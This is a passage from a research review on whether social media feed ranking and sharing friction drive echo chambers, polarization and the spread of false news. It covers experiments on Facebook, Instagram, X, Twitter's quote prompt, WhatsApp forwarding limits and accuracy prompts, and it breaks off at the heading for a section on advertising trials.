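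Researchers disagree about whether the ranking added to the segregation. In a letter to *Science*, Messing (2023, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*) pointed out that the increase after ranking appears when researchers group stories by website, but largely disappears when they treat each web page separately. He thinks the page-level figures are the right ones. Grouping by website can hide segregation. Suppose 90 conservatives and 10 liberals watch one YouTube video, and 10 conservatives and 90 liberals watch another. At page level, the audience for the video a conservative watched was on average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% conservative. For liberals the figure is 18%, so segregation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. At website level, all 200 people visited youtube.com, so segregation is zero.

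González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the page-level average hides effects in opposite directions. After ranking, segregation rose for links that friends and pages posted and fell sharply for links from groups. It also rose among the users most interested in politics. Messing considers these increases very small, while González-Bailón and Lazer consider them substantial.

Both sides seem to agree on the pattern, which gives little support to the idea that Facebook's ranking was the main thing dividing its users in 2020. Most of the segregation already existed in the posts available to be ranked. Messing even reads the figures as showing that ranking moved conservatives towards liberal content, perhaps because Facebook demoted posts that came close to breaking its rules.

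But software partly shapes the pool, since Facebook recommends friends, pages and groups. Neither the 2015 study nor the 2020 one measured the effects of those recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X provides some evidence that such effects exist, since the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts.

### Why studies disagree about echo chambers

Researchers have studied echo chambers for well over a decade without agreeing on how common they are, in large part because they measure different things. Studies that map who interacts with whom tend to find echo chambers, while studies that measure everything people see, or survey them about where they get their news, often do not. Most of the studies are about the United States, so they provide little evidence about countries with many parties.

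In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) found that two opposing camps looked isolated from each other in retweets but connected in mentions. They collected about 430,000 tweets from 2017 to 2019 on the Dutch argument over Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a character in the Sinterklaas festival whom white performers play in blackface. Only 3.5% of the links between users who retweeted each other joined a supporter of the character to an opponent, compared with 64.5% of the links between users who mentioned each other by name.

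Keuchenius and colleagues labelled a large sample of mentions by hand as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral, and trained a model to label the rest. About 82% of the relationships between the camps were negative, and about 97% of those within a camp were positive. The retweet map had therefore left out the hostility between the camps, which the mention map showed only as contact.

The Dutch users knew well what the other side thought, so they were not in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. They were closer to an echo chamber in the strict sense, although hostility in a tweet is not quite the same as distrust. Bruns (2026) also argues, in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, that isolation is the wrong problem to worry about. The Dutch study covers only people who tweeted about one unusually bitter dispute, so its exact percentages probably won't apply to people who mostly read. But Milli and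 colleagues found something similar in American feeds, where Twitter's ranking showed people more posts from the other side and more hostility.

The gap between reading and reacting is another source of disagreement. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built an imitation social network and gave people in Britain and the United States two minutes to browse a feed of politicians' posts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, in random order. The feed cut off each post after about 100 characters, so the researchers could record clicks on "Read more" separately from likes and shares.

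Across four studies, political leaning hardly predicted what people opened. Moving one standard deviation to the right raised the odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one by about 8%, but nearly doubled the odds of liking or sharing it. Judging these people by their likes would therefore make their reading seem much more partisan than it was.

The effect on reading might be larger on a real platform. Every post in the experiment was political, and a short extract shows less about a post's politics than an account's name, picture and replies do. Counting clicks on "Read more" also misses people who read the first line and scroll on. Still, the difference between reading and reacting appeared in all four studies.

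This matters for ranking as well as measurement, because a system that relies mainly on likes, reposts and replies is using people's most partisan behaviour. X now counts the time a user spends on a post, but gives it very little weight.

### How a ranking can build on users' preferences

The evidence so far suggests that users bring most of the one-sidedness themselves and that ranking adds a little. But these comparisons cover one period at a time, and a small effect might build up if users' reactions change the ranking and the new ranking changes what they click on next. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) modelled this loop and then tested it on people.

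In their model, readers arrive one after another at a list of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each reader clicks on one article and may then like or share it. The chance of clicking on an article depends on its place in the list and on how well its politics suit the reader:

**chance of a click ∝ β^(10 − rank) × the reader's taste for that political position**

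Each click then adds points to the article, and the articles with the most points go to the top for the next reader. There are separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers, and each list awards points as follows:

**points = (1 + η × liked or shared) × (1 − λ × from another group)**

"Liked or shared" and "from another group" each equal 1 if true and 0 if not. The platform chooses η, the reward for active reactions, and λ, the degree of personalization. When η and λ are both zero, everyone sees the same list of articles, ranked by clicks. When λ is 1, other groups have no effect on a group's list.

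D'Ignazi and colleagues first gave 432 Americans lists of articles in random order. They estimated that each place higher on the list made a click 1.09 times as likely (β = 1.09), so readers were about twice as likely to click on the top article as on an equally appealing one in tenth place (1.09⁹ ≈ 2.2). People preferred articles that matched their own views. Those at either extreme liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists.

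That last difference drives the loop. If η is 100, a click from a strongly left-wing reader, who reacts 50% of the time, is worth 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 points on average, while a click from someone who reacts 35% of the time is worth 36. The more extreme reader therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence on what the next person sees. Articles near the top also get more clicks, which earn them more points.

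The main experiment had 1,534 participants and lists that changed as people used them. Half of the lists had rewards and personalization switched off (η = 0, λ = 0), and the other half had both switched on (η = 100, λ = 1). With both on, left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on articles from the outer end of their own side and 15–20% less on centrist articles. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. Centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 in the neutral lists but fell to 5.5 in the right-wing readers' list, where articles from the far end of the right rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

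The experiment shows that the mechanism can work with real people, but several features probably make it look stronger than it would be in an ordinary feed. Every article was about gender policy, vaccination, immigration or climate change, and participants had to click on one. A like or share counted for 101 times as much as a click alone. The "extreme" category included outlets that the news-comparison site Ground News rates "left" or "right", not only those it rates "far left" or "far right". However, D'Ignazi and colleagues suspect that comments and other signals on real platforms, which the experiment lacked, could strengthen the loop.

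Each topic and setting had only three separate lists, too few to compare whole lists reliably. The researchers found the same pattern of significant results when they grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, though extremism did not rise significantly on climate change and polarization did not rise on gender policy.

The experiment also changed both settings at once. Only the simulations varied them separately, and there personalization had the larger effect on the distance between left and right. This suggests that reducing the reward for likes and shares would help less than letting readers from different groups influence the same list. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured only clicks, so their results don't show whether either change would alter opinions. Nyhan and colleagues measured opinions directly in a 2020 Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources.

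### Sorting between platforms

All of these studies take a platform's users as given, but people also choose which platforms to use. Truth Social, which Donald Trump's media company launched in 2022, attracted mainly conservatives. Many left-leaning users moved from X to Bluesky after Musk bought Twitter, and especially after the 2024 election. Mosleh and colleagues' data from January 2024 show how much platforms already differed in the politics and quality of the news their users shared, but not how many people had moved for political reasons or still used several platforms.

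The usual measurements can miss this kind of sorting. Suppose the two YouTube videos were instead two platforms, one with 90 conservatives and 10 liberals and the other with the reverse, and everyone on a platform saw the same posts. A researcher who studied either platform alone would find no segregation, because its conservatives and liberals would have identical feeds. But segregation across both platforms would be 0.64, as it was for the videos.

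The method Bakshy and colleagues used would have the same problem on a platform where 95% of the news leans one way. A user on the majority side who saw random posts would get only 5% cross-cutting news. Friends, ranking and clicks could reduce that share very little, so the method would attribute almost none of the user's one-sided exposure to them. A new ranking formula could not help that user much, since it can only reorder posts that people on the platform have written.

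## Do people's views change when the ranking is switched on or off?

Most of the comparisons so far measured only what people saw, what they clicked on, or how they felt seconds after reading a post. In two large experiments, researchers changed people's feeds for weeks and then asked about their politics. One team turned ranking off on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Another team, studying X in 2023, turned it off for some users and on for others who had not been using it.

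### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues published the first experiment in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* It was part of a larger project in which 17 outside academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and paid the main costs. According to the team's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

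The researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a random subset on each platform got a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranked one.

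Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the ranked feed. Compared with the average American user, the chronological group spent 37% more time on Facebook and the ranked group spent 73% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Some of the chronological group moved to TikTok and YouTube instead.

The posts changed too. In the first three rows of the table, the chronological figures are calculated by applying the percentage changes in the press release to the ranked feed's averages. The figures in the other two rows come from Iyer. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

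| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | no decrease |
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | – | – |
| Posts from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | – | – |

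So Facebook's ranking held back untrustworthy sources but favoured rude posts. It also showed people more from both political sides and less from moderate friends and mixed sources. Untrustworthy posts made up a 69% larger share of what the chronological group saw, but that group spent a fifth less time on the site and so probably saw fewer posts of every kind. If the number of posts seen fell in line with time, the group saw about a third more untrustworthy posts in total (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.33).

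Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, how far apart people stood on the issues, knowledge of the election or the news, or turnout, although they had predicted that it would reduce polarization. The estimate for affective polarization is tight, with a 95% margin of error that the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) puts at about ±0.03 standard deviations. By the figures he cites, a standard deviation is about 23 points on the 100-point scale, so the margin is about 0.7 of a point either way.

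### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ranked feed in the experiment was not Facebook's usual one. Around the November 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to make unreliable news less visible, and Guess and colleagues' paper did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news sites over the surrounding year, the critics found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021.

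Only part of what the measures did is public. Jackson, who worked on the congressional investigation into the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, describes twelve of the 63 from a leaked memo in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). One demoted posts in proportion to how likely Facebook's software rated them to contain hate speech or incitement. Others demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, news publishers with low quality scores, and users who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Meta dropped several of these at the end of November or in December, before the experiment ended, and brought them back after the attack.

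The objection is a good one for everyday Facebook, but the critics' own estimate doesn't overturn the finding. Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole experiment. This assumption favors the critics, since the election came nearly six weeks in. Without the measures, untrustworthy posts would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed (2.6 ÷ 0.76) instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would still be higher, by 28% instead of 69%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election falsehoods may have affected their figure.

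Guess and colleagues replied that their results had always been a comparison with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

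If the emergency measures made the ranked feed unusually clean, the experiment may have underestimated how much leaving the usual feed changes political attitudes. A companion experiment makes it less likely, though not impossible, that untrustworthy sources had a large effect that the first experiment missed. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that the project cut posts from these sources by about 70% in some participants' feeds for several months and found no measurable effects on attitudes. But that experiment ran during the same election. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) adds that the study counted anything Meta's system had not caught as trustworthy. According to the same critique, misleading posts about Covid vaccines that nobody flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that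 fact-checkers caught.

### Switching X's ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the Facebook experiment had answered only half of the question. Nearly everyone on a big platform has already used a ranked feed for years, so switching it off shows what happens when exposure stops, but not what the earlier exposure did. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, and some had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore switch ranking on for some users and off for others, without X's cooperation.

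The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned each one to the ranked or chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and completing a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 who completed it, 3,759 had used the ranked feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

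Each effect is a comparison between people who started in the same place:

**effect of switching on = average for chronological users moved to the ranked feed − average for chronological users who stayed**

The effect of switching off is the same calculation for people who started on the ranked feed. The table gives both, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
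| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the "switching on" column are statistically significant, and none in the other column are. On the Trump question, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out chance results. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction.

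Switching the ranking on or off did not change party loyalty or affective polarization, and the estimates are precise. For people who switched it on, the combined measure moved by −0.004 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranked posts made readers feel worse about the other side immediately afterwards, but that reaction evidently did not build into lasting dislike over seven weeks. People's opinions about a war or a prosecution seem easier to shift than their feelings about a party.

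The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved.

### Why switching off might not undo it

The ranked feed raised the share of conservative posts from about 15% to 17%, and the share of liberal posts only slightly. It also showed fewer posts from news outlets on both sides, with liberal outlets falling from 8.5% of posts to 3.7% and conservative ones from 3.2% to 1.3%. Either change might have moved opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues put most weight on a third: users followed new accounts.

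The proposed mechanism is that the ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including conservative activists, and users then follow some of these accounts. If they later return to the chronological feed, the recommendations stop, but posts from the newly followed accounts still appear. Switching off the ranking therefore removes much less of its influence than one might expect.

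Some of the data support this. The researchers looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such difference before the experiment. Switching the ranking off did not change the kinds of accounts people followed.

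The evidence also counts against the idea that seeing fewer posts from news outlets changed people's views. People who switched the ranking off saw many more posts from both liberal and conservative outlets, but their opinions did not change.

But the evidence about new follows comes from few people. It covers only participants who shared their X account names, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. Among them, 11.7% of the people who switched the ranking on followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. With under 300 people in each group, that is a difference of about ten people. The researchers also infer that the effect persists by comparing two different sets of users. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, which would have tested this directly.

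Those groups may differ in ways that matter. The ranked feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch to it. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and got similar results, but they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. If so, the 5.5-point shift might hold for a quarter of X's active users and be weak evidence about the rest.

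The small size of this group also makes the effects imprecise. The 95% intervals run from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations, so the true effects could be trivial or quite large. The evidence for a difference between switching on and switching off is stronger. The larger group's result for the combined index was +0.017 standard deviations, and its reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the result should have been near −0.12, far outside that range.

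The experiment's date also limits the findings. It took place after Musk had bought Twitter but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since rebuilt its ranking. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks that the system rewarded attention and that the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative in that setting. The same design could push opinions the other way in another country or year, he told Science Media Centre Spain (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). The persistence of followed accounts, if real, should depend much less on the year than the conservative direction of the shift in views does.

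### Use of social media and belief in false claims

Neither experiment's main results concern whether people can tell true claims from false ones. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) studied this using two large surveys that questioned the same Americans repeatedly, one about the 2020 election and the other about the Covid-19 pandemic. Both came with records of participants' online activity, so Garrett did not have to rely only on their memory of how much they used each site.

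His statistical method compares heavy users with light ones. It also tests whether people are worse at judging claims when they use a platform more than they usually do. Like the user baselines in Mosleh and colleagues' model, this second comparison removes the effect of stable traits such as education.

Garrett found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This fits the low average exposure to untrustworthy sources. But it is weaker evidence about ranking than an experiment would be, because Garrett studied how much people used a platform, not how the platform ordered their posts. A change over time, such as growing worry about the virus, could also affect both people's social media use and their judgement. The average across users may also not hold for the small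 group that sees most of the false news.

### What a null result can show

The Facebook and Instagram study produced a null result, meaning an estimate that researchers cannot distinguish from zero. Pan, one of the study's lead researchers, called the chronological feed "no silver bullet". The result suggests that if a regulator had ordered Meta to offer chronological feeds in the autumn of 2020, users who switched would have spent less time on the site and seen fewer insults on Facebook, but their feelings about the other party would have changed by less than a point within a few weeks.

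The result is much less informative about whether ranked feeds have helped polarize Americans over many years. Cunningham notes that affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over roughly 40 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.003 standard deviations in six weeks, the average time participants had spent on their new feed when they answered the survey. The experiment could detect only effects of about 0.03 or more, roughly ten times that. So even if ranked feeds had caused the whole increase at that steady pace, removing them for six weeks would not have produced a measurable change unless it also reversed some of the earlier increase.

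The experiment also left the rest of the platform unchanged, so writers still had the same reasons to post whatever the ranking rewarded. Milli and colleagues say this kind of experiment cannot capture the ranking's effect on what people post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomized trials work well for outcomes that arise separately in each person but poorly for polarization across a society.

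Platforms also change faster than researchers publish. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. By the time results from the 2020 experiment appeared, nobody could repeat it on the same version of Instagram.

Experiments that take people off a platform avoid the problem of followed accounts, because people who leave no longer see those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook for a month became less polarized, and suggest that their mechanism may help explain why leaving has political effects when switching off the ranking does not. Cunningham is more sceptical about that experiment. Its polarization index fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but the largest contribution came from a question about how often people had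 seen news that explained their own party's view, which people naturally see less often once they stop using Facebook. Neither measure of affective polarization changed significantly, so even leaving Facebook for a few weeks may do little to change how people feel about their political opponents.

Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarization is 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments could measure. He still doubts that it explains most of the increase in the United States, because polarization had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed, cable television and talk radio carry a lot of partisan material, and other countries that took up the internet show no consistent rise. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization also grew most among the groups least likely to be online. This last point is the weakest evidence about ranked feeds, because it stops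 four years before Twitter began to rank its timeline.

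## Does friction before sharing stop false posts or simply reduce all sharing?

Friction is an added step, delay or limit that makes sharing a post slightly harder, such as a screen that asks the user to confirm. Unlike a change in ranking, it acts after someone has seen a post and is about to share it. A platform can use it without deciding which posts are true, so friction may stop accurate posts as often as false ones.

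### How a small obstacle shrinks a cascade

Suppose each post in a cascade leads on average to 0.9 further shares. By the same formula as before, the cascade's expected size is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 posts. If friction stops one share in five, 0.9 falls to 0.72, and the expected size becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 posts. A 20% cut in sharing at each step therefore removes 64% of the posts, because stopping a share also stops the shares that would have followed it.

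The same mild cut does little to a post that is spreading fast and works best on posts that would have died out anyway. If each post leads to 3 further shares, friction leaves 2.4, and the cascade keeps growing. It first produces more than 1,000 shares in its eighth round instead of its seventh. Friction would have to stop more than two-thirds of the shares to make the cascade die out.

Reducing sharing does not necessarily make a feed more accurate. If 50 of 1,000 shared posts are false and friction removes a fifth of both true and false posts, 40 of the remaining 800 are false, which is still 5%. If the platform fills the gaps with posts from the same mix, someone who reads 50 posts a day will see as many false ones as before.

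An obstacle that stops the same share of true and false posts can still shrink false cascades more. In the earlier example, each share of a true story led to 0.5 further shares, and each share of a false one led to 0.85. Stopping a fifth of all shares lowers these to 0.4 and 0.68. The true cascade shrinks from 2 posts to about 1.7, and the false one from 6.7 to 3.1. If false stories really are more infectious, friction should therefore reduce their spread more, even when users don't think any harder about what they share.

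### Facebook's warning screen

Facebook added a screen to its News Feed that appeared when a user pressed "Share" on a post about Covid-19 or vaccines, a news article more than 90 days old, or an article that fact-checkers had rated false. It showed a short message and two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back". *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022), written by four Facebook employees, describes a randomized test of the Covid version. That version gave basic information about the website and pointed users to Facebook's Covid information page. Software selected links that contained Covid-related words, so the screen appeared on both accurate and false links.

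Users cancelled 45.82% of shares after seeing the screen, but they pressed "Go back" in only 4.51% of cases. The other cancellations came from clicks outside the message. Some of these users may have reconsidered, while others may have been trying to close the message and carry on sharing. The paper doesn't report how often people in the control group abandoned a share in Facebook's ordinary sharing window, so the screen probably caused fewer cancellations than the 45.82% figure suggests.

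The effect on what people saw was much smaller. Confirmed misinformation here means posts that outside fact-checkers had marked as such.

| Change in views | All posts | Confirmed misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

Confirmed misinformation may have lost a far larger share of its views than other material because the screen was well targeted, rather than because users became more careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Covid links made up 60% of the views of false health posts but only 7% of all health views, and that the screen cut views of every kind of Covid link by 21.5%. Views of false health posts would then fall by 12.9% and all health views by 1.5%, almost exactly what Facebook reported, even though no user had distinguished true posts from false ones. A platform might be content with either explanation, but targeting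 works only for topics that already attract many false claims.

Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues thought the test understated the effect of a full launch, because a cancelled share also keeps the link from people outside the treated group. However, users got used to the screen. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first viewing and the tenth, levelling off at around the fifth. The researchers took the levelling-off as a sign that the screen would stay useful. But these users had each tried to share at least ten Covid links, so the screen lost much of its effect on the people who shared the most.

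### Twitter's quote prompt

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to prompt users to write a quote tweet, which is a retweet with a comment. Users could still send a plain retweet, though many didn't realise it, according to Engadget.

Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two combined fell by 20%. Those figures imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of sharing, so their increase replaced few of the lost retweets. The additional quote tweets were also rarely thoughtful, as 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter restored the ordinary retweet button on 16 December. It said the prompt to comment had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing overall, and it did not report that users had become more selective about what they shared.

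Twitter's 20% fall in total sharing includes the later shares that were lost because an earlier one was stopped. If a typical post led to 0.5 further shares, stopping about 11% of shares at each step would have been enough to cause the 20% fall.

In *Sharing News Left and Right* (2024), the economists Ershov and Morales independently studied the change using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets that outside raters considered less factual had no larger a fall than the others and, if anything, a slightly smaller one. This is what we would expect from an obstacle that ignores content, and it doesn't support the hope that false stories would lose more retweets because they spread more readily.

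Ershov and Morales found that the prompt reduced retweets by about 20% for left-wing outlets and 5% for right-wing ones. If a left-wing and a right-wing outlet had each been getting 100 retweets, the right-wing outlet's share of the total would have risen from 50% to about 54%. Traffic from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, and fell more for left-wing outlets.

The most likely explanation is that conservative users ignored the prompt more often. The researchers checked several others, including bots, the tone of the tweets and outlets' hostility to "big tech", and none explained the difference. They also found that college football teams, whose tweets aren't about politics, lost fewer retweets in mainly Republican counties than in Democratic ones.

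Twitter gave the prompt to everyone at once, so Ershov and Morales had no randomized control group, and news about the election was changing at the same time. That makes the 15% estimate less certain than the gap between outlets. The gap matters because most supersharers were registered Republicans who apparently retweeted by hand all day. If people like them are also the least likely to stop at a prompt, friction will have the least effect on the accounts that share most of the false news.

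### Limits on forwarding

The messaging app WhatsApp has no ranked feed, and its end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages to find false ones. It has limited forwarding instead. In July 2018, after rumours on the app had led to mob killings in India, it began a test that let users forward a message to at most 20 chats at once, or five in India, according to Fortune (2018). It extended the limit of five to all users in 2019, as Nieman Lab reported. WhatsApp says its early limits cut forwarding by 25% worldwide.

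In April 2020 WhatsApp further restricted messages that had already been forwarded many times, letting users send them to only one chat at a time. A spokesperson said the number of such messages fell by 70% (9to5Google, 2020). *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (The Star, 2022) describes a later limit of one group chat at a time.

The 2020 limit avoids one weakness of the mild obstacle in the cascade example because it applies only after a message has travelled far. If each recipient would have forwarded a message to three chats, cutting that to one could stop the growth, but a 20% reduction could not. However, the limit applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again, and one group chat can contain many people. WhatsApp's figures also count all messages, true and false, so the company can't say whether the false share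 fell.

*Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) gives a reason to think friction might stop false posts. Messages tend to change as people pass them on. In the paper's example, a tweet inviting people to watch a "street style shooting" for an advertisement at Oxford Circus in London turned, within minutes, into a warning about gunfire. The more steps a message has travelled, the more chances people have had to garble it.

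In their model, a message makes one of two claims, for example that a vaccine is safe or that it is dangerous. Each time somebody passes it on, a true message turns false with probability a, and a false one turns true with probability b. Rearranging their formula gives

**chance that a message is true after t steps = (b + a × Mᵗ) ÷ (a + b), where M = 1 − a − b**

In the researchers' worked example, a true message has a 10% chance of becoming false at each step (a = 0.10), and a false one has a 3% chance of becoming true (b = 0.03). A message that starts out true is 90% likely to be true after one step, 61% after five, 52% after seven and 48% after eight. After very many steps the probability approaches 23%, whether or not the original was true. A platform that wanted most surviving messages to be true would therefore stop them after seven steps (the exact threshold is 7.5).

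A platform can cap the length of a forwarding chain without anyone reading the message. But it must track how far each message has come, which may be difficult, so Jackson and colleagues also considered capping the number of people each user can forward to. This helps because distant sources make up a larger share of the total when each person hears from more people. If everyone hears from two people, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible sources within four steps, and about half of them are four steps away. If everyone hears from ten people, 90% of the possible sources are four steps away. In the worked example, where people pass on a fifth of what they hear, true messages outnumber false ones on average only if each user can forward to fewer than 4.6 people.

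WhatsApp's limit of five is close to that number by coincidence, since the researchers chose the rates to illustrate the model. If people passed on half of what they heard, the same formula would give a limit of fewer than two. Shorter chains help most when people retype, edit or exaggerate messages, which they often do. They help less on platforms where a forward button copies messages exactly, or when somebody invented the claim in the first place. Jackson and colleagues cite an internet meme that changed in about 11% of its more than 470,000 reposts.

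### A feed without reshares

The academics who worked with Meta also tested removing reshares altogether. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting American Facebook users to feeds without reshared posts for three months around the 2020 election.

These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less and visited fewer partisan news stories. They also knew less about the news by the end, though the researchers were unsure how far this would apply to Facebook's users as a whole. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly.

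Removing every reshare from people's feeds for three months is a much stronger treatment than a warning screen, which leaves most reshares in place. Since it didn't measurably change how people felt about the other party, a prompt that removes a fifth of reshares is unlikely to do so in the same period. Participants' news knowledge also fell, which shows that cutting reshares indiscriminately can do harm, since they carry accurate reports as well as false ones. Like the chronological-feed experiment, though, this one changed only the participants' own feeds, so it can't show what would happen if nobody could reshare.

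### Reminders about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a message that reminds people to consider whether something is true. Unlike a sharing limit or a confirmation screen, it doesn't make sharing any harder. It is based on the idea that most people would rather share accurate news but aren't thinking about accuracy as they scroll. If so, a reminder should reduce the sharing of false posts without affecting other sharing.

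In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, during the 2022 US midterm campaign and asked whether they wanted to share one. One group had to make an extra click to confirm. A second group first read a warning that a lot of false news was circulating and that they should think carefully. A third learned that a fact-checking organisation had checked the two false tweets and got a link to its findings. A fourth had to judge each tweet's accuracy and political slant before deciding. With no intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% a true one.

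| Intervention | Change in sharing false tweets | Change in sharing true tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Extra click | −3.6 points | no effect |
| Warning about false news | −11.5 points | +8.1 points |
| Offer of a fact-check | −13.6 points | −7.8 points |
| Judging the tweets first | −14.1 points | no effect |

The extra click cut false sharing slightly without affecting true sharing, a better result than Ershov and Morales found for Twitter's prompt. The warning worked best overall. But participants could share only one of the four tweets, a limit real feeds don't have, so someone deterred from sharing a false tweet might have shared a true one instead. This may explain part of the 8.1-point rise in true sharing.

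To find out why the interventions worked, Guriev and colleagues built a model in which people share for three reasons. They want to seem well informed, to persuade others, and to signal which side they are on. In simplified form, the appeal of sharing a tweet is

**appeal = a × how true it seems + b × how well it fits the user's politics + c × (the two multiplied together)**

An intervention can change how true a tweet seems, how much the user cares about truth, or how much trouble it is to share. The interventions worked mainly by making people think about their reputation and by making sharing more trouble. Changes in how true the tweets seemed accounted for almost none of the effect, even for the fact-check. So a fall in sharing does not imply that people's beliefs have become more accurate.

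### The advertising trials on Facebook and Twitter

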